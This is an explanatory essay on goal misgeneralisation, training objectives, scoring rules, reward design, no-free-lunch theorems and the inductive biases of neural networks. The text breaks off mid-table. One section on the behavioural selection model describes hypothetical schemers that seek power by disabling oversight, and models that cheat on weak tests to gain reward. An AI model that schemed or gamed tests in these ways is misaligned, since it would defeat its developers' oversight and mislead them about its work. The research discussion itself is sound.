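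This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The reward was correct, since the program received it only for reaching coins.

The selection explanation is correct here but incomplete. The program runs to the right because running to the right earned rewards in training. But heading for the coin would have earned them too, and the selection explanation doesn't account for why the program learned one and not the other. Like the line and the curve that fit the same three points, the two goals agree in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

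Even the description "running to the right" might have been wrong, because the program could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To check, the researchers made the wall passable. The program reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to test whether a program has a goal or only habits. They compare how probable its path would be for a system that pursues some goal with how probable it would be for an arbitrary rule linking observations to actions. They tried this on scripted paths in a small grid. The method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7 per cent for a path that mostly wandered at random. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

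They also compare their results with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food or love. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection shaped most human goals only indirectly. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. Natural selection shaped how people learn, whereas training adjusted the CoinRun program's behaviour directly.

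### Motives that training selects equally

A language model's behaviour in training may fit many more goals than the CoinRun program's did. In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to help predict which of those goals a system will have. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how their model works.

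The model concerns cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a system that influence its actions. A pattern's actions during training have consequences, such as a high reward, and one possible consequence is that training preserves the pattern, so that it still influences the system after release. The more a pattern's own actions help to preserve it, the more likely it is to drive behaviour later. Several kinds of pattern do well by this measure:

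- Fitness-seekers aim for influence after release, or for something closely tied to it such as reward, as an end in itself.
- Schemers aim for influence after release as a means, because it would give them power to pursue some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that earned reward in training, such as making a program pass its tests or flattering the user.

If a programming exercise has tests so weak that a program listing the expected answers gets full reward, a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a well-tuned kludge would all write that program. After release, a schemer would look for ways to take power from people, such as disabling oversight, while a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get a high score. A kludge would be unlikely to carry out a new strategy competently. A developer who sees a model cheat on tests can infer that training rewarded cheating,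 but not which of these behaviours to expect then. Because all three kinds of model would cheat, cheating is also weak evidence that reward has become the model's goal.

The motives tie exactly only if every pattern always finds the highest-scoring behaviour. In practice, a kludge might miss a trick that a fitness-seeker would find, or a schemer might wrongly conclude that training was over, and training would then favour some motives over others. The follow-up also notes that the model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives. It predicts that motives will keep changing during use, especially if AI systems gain better memory and ways to communicate. Because the post reports no experiments, it supports a claim about which motives good behaviour in training cannot rule out, but not an estimate of how common each one is.

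### What decides between equal scores

When two goals fit the training reward equally well, developers can sometimes influence which one a program learns by changing the training data. When just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the program went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that scattering the coins across the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the program to cope with coins anywhere. The reward was the same throughout, so by Woodward's test the position of the coins in training is part of why the original program ran past them. More varied data can also have less effect than expected. In a maze game with a piece of cheese as the prize, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before the program stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

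When the training data fit two goals equally well, inductive bias may determine which one a system learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, but the program went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Something in the network or its learning rule must have made colour easier to learn.

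Langosco and colleagues found another such difference inside the CoinRun program, which consists of an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The actor kept moving right, even through the wall, whereas the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall. The critic's estimates did not depend significantly on whether a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. They may be right, but the two also had slightly different objectives, because the critic learned to predict reward and the actor learned to obtain it.

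Some goals may also be easier to learn because they provide more frequent feedback. In one game, a program earned a reward for each chest it opened. Every chest needed a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When researchers gave the program levels with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect keys it didn't need. Picking up a key had never earned a reward in itself, but it happened often during training and usually led to one.

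The learning algorithm can also affect behaviour. *CoinRun* (2023), a report on a method called Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, describes a program that learned to go for the coin even though the coin was on the right in all its rewarded training levels. The program received no reward information in the test levels but continued to learn there, so both its data and its algorithm differed from the original program's.

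Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several training runs with different random seeds, so chance seems to have played little part in their experiments. In other cases, separate runs produce networks that generalise differently. If those runs share an objective, data and network design, the difference must come from something random, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples.

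## Where training objectives come from

Developers choose the training objective and write it into the code. They might derive it from a requirement or a wider objective, have a program learn it, or justify it by what the system is for. Each of these explanations of their choice takes something as given.

### Honest probabilities

Pre-training uses the logarithmic loss, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to what happened. Its main attraction is that a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities are the true ones.

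Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster who reports a chance of q has an average loss of

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

If she reports 0.7, this comes to 0.611. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, it comes to 0.765. The slope of the formula is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.7, so no other report gives as low a value. *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule*, an entry in The Book of Statistical Proofs, proves the same result for any true chance.

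A simpler loss would be one minus the probability given to whatever happened. Its average is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. An honest report of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, but a report that rain is certain gives only 0.3, so the forecaster can lower this linear loss by exaggerating.

Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true probabilities give the lowest average loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) says Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. In 1950 he proposed the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If the true chance of rain is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25.

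The logarithmic score is therefore not the only one that rewards honesty. For a yes-or-no event, any smooth curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that bends downwards all the way gives a strictly proper score. If the forecaster reports q, her loss depends on the tangent to the curve at q. It is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. Her average loss is the tangent's height at the true chance. Because the curve bends downwards, the tangent lies above it everywhere except at q, so her average loss is lowest when she reports the true chance. The curve q(1 − q) gives Brier's score. Waghmare and Ziegel present the general theorem behind this construction.

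### Singling out the logarithm

To get the logarithm, one needs a further axiom called locality, which requires the loss to depend only on the probability given to what actually happened. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that the logarithm is the only smooth score that is both local and strictly proper. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short version of the proof. Let three outcomes have true chances p₁, p₂ and p₃, and let f(x) be the loss when the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of x. The average loss is

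p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃)

If an honest report gives the lowest average penalty, then moving a tiny amount of probability in that report from one outcome to another must barely change the average. This requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂), where f′ is the slope of f. Since the equation must hold for any probabilities, x × f′(x) must be the same for every x. If the penalty for being certain of the right answer is zero, f must be a multiple of the logarithm. McCutcheon also shows that the result holds without assuming that f is smooth.

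The proof requires at least three outcomes. With two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every score is local and the rain example gives no reason to prefer the logarithm to Brier's score.

McCutcheon defends locality with an example involving a coin and a die, either of which may be biased. Someone tosses the coin and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails followed by a six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number, while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. Brier's score, summed over the three outcomes, gives Amy a penalty of 0.14 and Beatrice 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. The logarithmic loss is about 0.357 for both.

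The argument is less convincing when some outcomes are closer together than others. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecaster who put most of her probability near 20 seems to have done better than one who put most of it near 5, even if both gave the same small probability to exactly 21. Meteorologists often use a strictly proper, non-local score that gives credit for near misses.

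Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the logarithmic loss is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster's loss is 11.5 if she gave it one chance in 100,000 and 23 if she gave it one in 10 billion, although she would rarely have had good grounds for either probability. If she gave it no chance, her loss is infinite. McCutcheon finds this infinite loss reasonable, because someone who gives an event no chance should be willing to keep betting against it however often she loses. Selten preferred Brier's score and gave his own axioms that single it out. So a developer who derives the logarithmic loss from axioms still has to explain the choice of axioms.

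The choice among strictly proper scores matters because real models fall short of the true probabilities, and the scores can rank imperfect estimates differently. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1, and one model gives it 0.01 while another gives it 0.25. The 0.25 estimate has the better average logarithmic loss (0.398 versus 0.470, where lower is better), but the 0.01 estimate has the better average Brier score (0.0981 versus 0.1125, where lower is also better). Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores produce different inductive biases when data are limited.

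Sometimes an objective is chosen because a computer can calculate it. Some models give only the relative probabilities of pictures, because calculating an actual probability would require a sum over all possible pictures. The logarithmic loss is therefore usually impractical for these models. In 2005 Hyvärinen proposed a method that needs only the relative probabilities, and it was important in the development of diffusion models, which many image generators use.

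These derivations justify an objective better than they explain how a developer came to use it. Minimising the logarithmic loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the most popular method of fitting probability distributions in statistics, and a developer may have taken it from a textbook without thinking about locality. The derivation also assumes that the developer wants honest probabilities. A language model's probabilities are about text, so if most writers who begin a certain sentence finish it with a popular myth, the model lowers its loss by giving the myth a high probability.

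### A reward derived from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, derive a reward from a wider objective. They note that the theory of reinforcement learning works with any reward and therefore doesn't explain where rewards come from. Their proposal borrows the idea of fitness from evolution. The best reward for a learner is the one that leads it to the highest average fitness across a range of environments. A later paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

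r* = arg max over r in R of the average of F(h)

"Arg max" means the choice of r that makes the average largest. R is the set of rewards the learner could use. The average is over environments drawn at random from some distribution. h is the history that results when the learner uses the reward r in one of them, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

In one experiment, a simulated learner lives in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal stops its hunger for one step. Water adds nothing to its fitness, but it can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each learner lived for 75,000 steps.

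The best reward function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. It therefore penalised thirst, although fitness depended only on hunger. Every function that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. With some other functions, learners spent so much effort avoiding thirst that they didn't eat often enough.

In every environment in the experiment, a learner has to drink to keep eating, and the thirst penalty reflects this. The locations of the food and water varied, so each learner had to find them for itself.

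A learner can achieve more fitness when its reward is not simply fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the learner's limitations. In their main example, a simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, a new one appears in another corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it may need to look eight steps ahead to reach a worm. When no worm is within its planning range, a bird rewarded only for worms moves at random. An extra reward for actions it hasn't taken recently makes it search more systematically, so it eats more worms. Birds that could plan eight or more steps ahead gained nothing from the extra reward.

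In a variation, the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square. When worms were the only source of reward, it ate about one every 116,000 steps. A bird that always moved at random ate far more, about 6 every 1,000 steps. With the best combination of rewards, the first bird ate about 75 every 1,000 steps, compared with about 115 for a bird that kept track of where it had already looked.

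Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without such limits would do best with the designer's own objective as its reward. If so, explaining why a reward is good requires describing the learner as well as the goal, and a reward that suits one learner may be pointless for a more capable one.

The formula defines the best reward but doesn't guarantee that any process will find it. In the experiments, the researchers found good rewards by trying thousands. The formula also doesn't explain where the fitness measure comes from. For animals, fitness is reproductive success, which nobody had to choose, so the explanation of their rewards can end in natural selection, a process that has no objective. For an AI system, the developer's goal takes the place of fitness, and that goal needs its own explanation.

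### Learned objectives

Trying every possible reward takes too long for large systems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method for a program to adjust its own reward as it runs, in whatever direction best serves the designer's goals. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* builds on the same framework, in which a learned reward is good to the extent that it helps the learner collect the task's reward, which people supply.

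Developers of language models often learn a reward from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a network called a reward model learns to score answers. If it gives two answers scores of a and b, a common formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If the two answers score 2 and 1, the probability that the person preferred the first is about 73 per cent. The logarithmic loss is 0.31 if they did and 1.31 if they preferred the second. Training lowers the average loss over many comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well.

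The outer objective here is the logarithmic loss on people's comparisons of answers. The developers chose this objective, the raters, and the instructions the raters received. If the raters tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model will learn to give such answers high scores. The comparisons can show how much better one answer is than another but not whether either is good, because adding 5 to every score would not change the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another.

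In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues had a program learn the update rule, which turns a learner's experience into changes to its weights. A separate network, the meta-network, received records of game-playing programs' actions and rewards, and produced targets for their future predictions and choices. The researchers then adjusted the meta-network so that programs trained with its targets would earn more reward. A rule discovered on 57 Atari video games outperformed existing rules on those games, and did well on benchmarks not used in discovering it.

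No person wrote the targets, so each game-playing program's immediate objective came from learning. But the meta-network's own objective was the reward the programs earned in their games. People designed the games and their scoring, and the researchers chose to use them. Another program could learn this outer objective too, but it would need some standard for choosing one outer objective over another.

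### Reasons for wanting something

People choose the outer objective because they want something, and David Hume thought that explanations of what people want must come to an end. In the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and he wants that because illness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume concludes that people must want something for its own sake, because they can't go on forever wanting each thing for the sake of another.

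Developers' reasons seem to follow the same pattern. A developer may use the logarithmic loss to get accurate predictions, and want accurate predictions because they make the product more useful to doctors. She may want that so doctors can treat more patients, who would then suffer less. If asked why she wants people to suffer less, she may have no further reason to give.

Hume's argument concerns reasons, and something can have a cause even when nobody has a reason for it. The man's hatred of pain presumably has an evolutionary history, but he doesn't hate pain in order to have offspring, just as a nutcracker bird doesn't store seeds for that reason. The thirst penalty in the grid experiment is a simple model of this. The learner doesn't derive the penalty from fitness, but the researchers can explain why learners with the penalty did better. Whether a trained system wants what its reward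 measures is a separate question. Hume would probably have accepted the distinction between reasons and causes, since he traced human sentiments to the way animals are made, and the way they are made to a supreme will.

An ultimate end can therefore be explained even if the person who holds it has no further reason for it. The explanation still may not justify the end. If the developer learned that her concern for suffering came from her upbringing, she would know why she had it, but this would not give someone who didn't share the concern a new reason to adopt it.

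Coherentists about ends dispute that all reasons must lead to an ultimate end. Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), argues that people can reason about the things they want for their own sake by making them more specific and fitting them together. Suppose a company wants its model to be helpful and honest, and finds that users like flattery. It might decide that being helpful means giving people what they would want if they were well informed, which rules out most flattery. The company would then have improved its idea of helpfulness without deriving it from a higher goal.

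This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can reason about ultimate ends, and it describes how developers often revise their objectives. It does less to explain why they have those ends. Another company might want its model to entertain users and keep them talking for as long as possible, and these ends also fit together well. To explain why one company trains for honesty and the other for long conversations, we would have to look at their founders, customers and business models.

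## Why every learner needs an inductive bias that experience did not supply

Developers write down a system's objective but seldom its inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems, which are mathematical results about learning, limit how far a system can make up for this by working out from experience which generalisations to prefer. The simplest of these theorems can be proved just by counting.

### Counting the functions that fit

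*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner has seen that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and has to predict what it returns for 0.

Any such function is a list of 19 outputs, one for each input. The observations fix three of these outputs and leave 16 open. Each open output can take 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. If we also fix the output for input 0, 15 outputs stay open and 19¹⁵ functions remain, or about 15 quintillion. This number is the same whichever value we choose, so exactly one nineteenth of the candidates return 0 for input 0, one nineteenth return 1, and so on up to 18.

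The general result has the same proof. If there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. At any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible output. More data leaves fewer functions, but they are still split evenly among the possible outputs at every unseen input.

Testing a guess on fresh data doesn't help either. Suppose the learner picks a candidate at random, checks it at the inputs 1 and 2, and keeps picking until one passes. The successful candidate is a random choice among the functions that fit five points instead of three, so its chance of being right at 0 is still one in 19. A Bayesian learner, which updates a probability for each function as data arrive, has the same chance if it starts with all functions equally probable.

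Most people would guess that the function is f(x) = x and that the answer is 0. A cubic that also fits the data is

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the arithmetic wraps round after 18, like a clock with 19 hours. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 on this clock, so the cubic returns 9.

People often defend the straight line on the grounds that it belongs to a small family, but the cubic belongs to a family of the same size. There are 361 straight lines on this clock (19 slopes times 19 intercepts) and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, so it is less impressive when one of the polynomials fits. Learning theorists have proved that a learner restricted to a small family will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. But there are also only 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and a learner restricted to these would pick the cubic.

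A learner with no preferences has no grounds for calling the first family natural and the second rigged, even though Ebtekar and colleagues built the second around the cubic after seeing the data. The better choice is the first family if the true function is the line and the second if it is the cubic. The guarantee for small families doesn't identify which family contains a good answer. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule either, since it works terribly for the simple function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten.

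### Are all learners equal?

David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, drew the stronger conclusion that every learner does equally well on inputs it hasn't seen if we average over all possible functions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a bowl of oatmeal that is tasty on some mornings and not on others. Each morning, a learner predicts whether today's bowl will be tasty from what happened on earlier mornings. Three mornings have eight possible histories. Every learner gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one history. Anyone who knows the learner's rule and which of its predictions were right can reconstruct the history, so each of the eight patterns of right and wrong answers matches exactly one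 history. The average score across the eight histories is therefore one half, whether the learner always predicts "tasty", expects today to be like yesterday, or expects the opposite.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the result to cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several learning methods on data held back from them and picks the one that did best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that did worst. The two procedures perform equally well on average over all possible functions, yet Wolpert can hardly imagine a scientist who would use anti-cross-validation. He infers that scientists who trust cross-validation are implicitly assuming something about which functions the world contains, although nobody has managed to state the assumption formally.

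These averages give every function the same weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all the functions in the first example are equally probable, the output at each input is independent of all the others, as though each had been chosen by rolling a 19-sided die. The three known values then contain no information about the fourth for any learner to find. Similarly, George Boole noticed in 1854 that if every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the rest, we cannot use the colours of the balls we have drawn to predict the colours of the others.

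Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that he assumes such a world. He uses the equal weights only as a tool for comparing learners. In his view, knowing that the real world favours some functions doesn't help us choose a learner unless we can say which functions it favours. He also proved a theorem that averages over all possible weightings of the functions. If one learner does better than another under some weightings, it does correspondingly worse under the rest.

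Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the new theorem has the same problem one level up, because it gives every weighting the same weight. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to possible worlds, and think Wolpert needs to justify doing so.

Wolpert is right that "the world is not uniform" is too vague to support any particular learner, because a world full of cubics through (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11) would not be uniform either. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that his claim that all learners do equally well on average depends on a weighting he has given no good reason to accept.

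### No universal learner

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker result that needs no weighting. Every learner that uses data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

In the first example, the learner makes some prediction for each of the 16 unseen inputs after the three observations. Some function agrees with the observations but differs from every one of these predictions. If that is the true function, the learner is wrong at every unseen input, while a second learner that ignores its data and always returns that function is right everywhere. So no learner that uses data alone is universal, in the sense of doing well wherever some learner could.

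Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves that a learner's failures are, in one sense, far more common than its successes. In his setting, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and tries to predict each digit before it appears. It succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes.

Suppose a learner succeeds on a sequence, and we cut the sequence after the learner's last mistake. The digits before the cut and the learner's rule determine all the digits after it, because every later prediction is correct. So for each finite string that could come before the cut, there is at most one sequence on which the learner succeeds. The finite strings are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the learner succeeds on at most countably many sequences. But the endless sequences are uncountable, because any numbered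 list would leave some out. Every learner therefore fails on uncountably many sequences.

Most of those sequences follow no rule a computer could carry out, so one might not expect any learner to predict them. Belot therefore also considers the case where every sequence can be generated by a program and every learner can be run by one. Both the successes and failures are then countable, but he proves that the failures are still more common in a subtler, topological sense. We can't infer from either result how often a learner will meet the sequences it can't predict, since that depends on the world.

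Belot quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that for every learning machine there is a better one. For any machine, we can construct a sequence that it fails to learn, by making each digit the opposite of the machine's prediction. But we can then build another machine that learns both this sequence and everything the first machine could learn. The second machine is better than the first, which conflicts with the idea that all learners are equal.

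Many standard methods need the user to supply a family of hypotheses as well as data, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think such methods can be justified relative to that family. But the bias is then in the family, which someone has to choose.

### Learning a bias from earlier tasks

If the data for a task can't supply the bias, perhaps earlier tasks can. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. In the standard theory of learning, someone gives the learner a family of hypotheses. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) instead gives the learner many tasks and a collection of families, and the learner looks for a family that works well across the tasks.

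The learner needs many tasks because the best family for a single task would contain only the right answer, so finding that family would mean solving the task. In Baxter's handwriting example, one task is to tell the letter A from all other characters, another is to tell B from all others, and so on. A program that first corrects small rotations and shifts in each image will do better on all of these tasks, including those for letters it wasn't trained on.

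Baxter worked out how much data this takes when the bias consists of the features that a neural network computes from its input. The number of examples needed for each task grows in proportion to

a + b/n

where a is the number needed if the right features are already known, b measures the complexity of the possible sets of features, and n is the number of tasks. Suppose a is 100, b is 10,000 and we ignore constant factors. A learner with one task needs 10,100 examples, while a learner with 100 tasks needs only 200 for each. For the features to work on new tasks too, the number of tasks has to grow in proportion to b. Baxter also describes an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn another 2,600.

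Baxter's learner does get a bias from experience, but only because he gives it a collection of families to choose from and what he calls an environment of related tasks. In such an environment, new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used meta-learning to give a network a bias they chose. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They wrote a program that generates these languages at random from a few basic operations and produces those with short definitions more often than those with long ones. This distribution is a Bayesian prior that favours simple languages.

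They then used these languages to adjust the starting weights of an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. In each of 25,000 episodes, the researchers trained a copy of the network on sample strings from one language and tested it on other strings from the same language. They used the copy's errors to change the original network's starting weights, so that a new copy would learn that language better.

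McCoy and Griffiths tested the result on 56 formal languages. The network needed about as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the purpose. A network with the same architecture and learning procedure but random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program, so the starting weights made the difference. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on the same method of meta-learning, suggests that such starting weights may already contain machinery that many tasks need, and that they may affect how new examples change the network.

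In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) deny that the network acquired the intended prior. McCoy and Griffiths gave the network only 6 to 15 passes through the examples of each new language. When Well and colleagues allowed about 50, the network kept improving on its training strings but got worse at predicting new ones. A Bayesian learner with a suitable prior would normally resist this overfitting.

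They also looked at the language in which a number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's test, which uses only the 25 most common strings. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As. Training on 100,000 strings raised that limit to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule, so it would succeed at any length.

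Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz point out in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) that an earlier mathematical result shows that this kind of meta-learning estimates a prior, but not that it is the prior from which the researchers drew the tasks. The prior the network learns also depends on its architecture.

These are good objections to the claim that McCoy and Griffiths copied a particular bias into the network, but much weaker ones to the claim that the network got a bias from earlier tasks. Well and colleagues accept that the network's starting weights were favourable, which is enough to count as an inductive bias. But the tasks came from a prior that McCoy and Griffiths had chosen, so the network's experience already reflected a preference for simple languages.

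### The same count one level up

Wolpert suggests recording how well various methods do on real problems and learning from the record which method to use. He warns that the no-free-lunch theorems limit this large-scale meta-learning too. Ebtekar and colleagues give a short proof of this.

There are 19¹⁹ functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. If we give each function a serial number, we can write a series of tasks, each of which is to learn one of these functions, as a list of serial numbers. That list is itself a function from positions to serial numbers. Predicting the next task is therefore an ordinary learning problem, and the count from the first example applies to it.

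This is easier to check in a smaller case, where the only inputs and outputs are 0 and 1, so there are four possible functions. Suppose the learner will face four tasks, and the answer to each of the first two is the function that returns its input unchanged. The answers to the last two can be any of 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of functions. Each function is the answer to the third task in exactly four of those pairs, so the one that has already come up twice has no advantage.

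Suppose the learner has seen m out of N tasks, each a function with n possible inputs and k possible outputs. The series could continue in k to the power (N − m)n ways, and each possible function comes next in k to the power (N − m − 1)n of them. The proof even lets the learner see every past function in full, which real learners rarely do.

This result does not apply to Baxter's learner because he assumes that future tasks come from the same source as past ones. That assumption rules out some of the series included in the count, such as a hundred handwriting tasks followed by tasks in which straightening the image removes the information needed for the answer.

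A learner could try to check the assumption against its experience of earlier environments, but those environments also form a series. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that any procedure for deciding whether another procedure is adequate is itself a procedure, so its adequacy has to be decided too. The paper traces the difficulty to David Hume, who argued that experience can't establish that the future will resemble the past, because any argument from experience already assumes this. Nelson Goodman added in 1955 that one also has to choose the respects in which the future will resemble the past. The line and the cubic, for example, continue different patterns in the same three observations.

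Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to equal weights is just as strong here. The count proves only that, without an assumption about how tasks are related, past tasks give no reason to expect one next task over another. Real tasks may well be related, so the count doesn't prove that a real meta-learner will do no better than chance.

### Selection in a toy population

Evolution seems to be a counterexample, because it has produced animals that learn well even though nobody gave the first microbes a theory of the world. Ebtekar and colleagues examine this case with an imaginary population of creatures, so large that every function from the first example has creatures that compute it. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

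If all functions are equally common at the start, one nineteenth of the creatures survive each day. All the survivors of the third day gave the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. Suppose the input on the fourth day is 0. Only one nineteenth of these survivors return the right answer, 0, so about 5 per cent survive, the same as on the first day, and the three days of selection have given the population no advantage.

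A slightly uneven starting population changes the result. Suppose that one creature in a thousand computes f(x) = x and the rest are evenly spread over all the functions. The survival rate on the first day is still about 5 per cent. But the creatures that compute f(x) = x survive every day, while only one in 6,859 of the others survives the first three days. By the end of the third day, the creatures that compute f(x) = x make up 87 per cent of the population, and on the fourth day 88 per cent of the population survives.

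The uneven start also has to suit the environment. If the extra creatures compute the cubic instead, they too make up 87 per cent of the population after three days. On the fourth day they return 9 and die, and fewer than 1 per cent of the creatures survive, far fewer than with an even start. The days of selection were identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting population.

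Real evolution almost certainly had an uneven start. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even before life began, so functions that a simple circuit can compute would have been more common than others. Selection could then build on this. (Their own view is that learners should favour short programs, relative to the information they already have.)

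Their results support the claim that experience can be part of the justification for relying on a bias but never all of it. Someone who relies on a bias because it worked in the past is assuming that the next case will be like the past ones. If they defend this assumption by saying that it has also worked in the past, they are making it again. The same is true of biases that evolved, since a bias that has helped organisms survive for billions of years could still fail tomorrow.

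Experience still contributes a lot. In the toy population, only one creature in a thousand needed to start with a preference for three days of selection to spread it.

The first bias can still have a cause, even though experience did not supply it. The theorems concern which functions are compatible with the data, not how a learner came to prefer one of them. Chemistry could explain why simple functions were common in the earliest populations, although no creature had learned to prefer them. Similarly, a neural network is biased towards some functions before training, and researchers can look for the causes in its architecture, optimiser and random starting weights.

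## How architecture and optimiser give a network its inductive bias

Training adjusts a network's weights, and the function those weights compute determines the network's predictions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights the parameter-function map. The architecture fixes this map before training starts. If a million settings compute one function and ten compute another, a program that searches through settings will probably find the first function, even though nobody programmed it to favour that function.

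### The settings of a single unit

A single unit with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit returns 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

exceeds 0. Otherwise it returns 0. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. They are shared very unevenly among the 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs:

| Function | Number of settings |
|---|---|
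| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, including AND and OR | 1 each |
| XOR (exactly one input is 1), its negation, and NAND (not both inputs are 1) | 0 |

For example, when b is −1, the sum can exceed 0 only if both weights and both inputs are 1. So eight of the nine settings with b = −1 always return 0, and the ninth computes AND.

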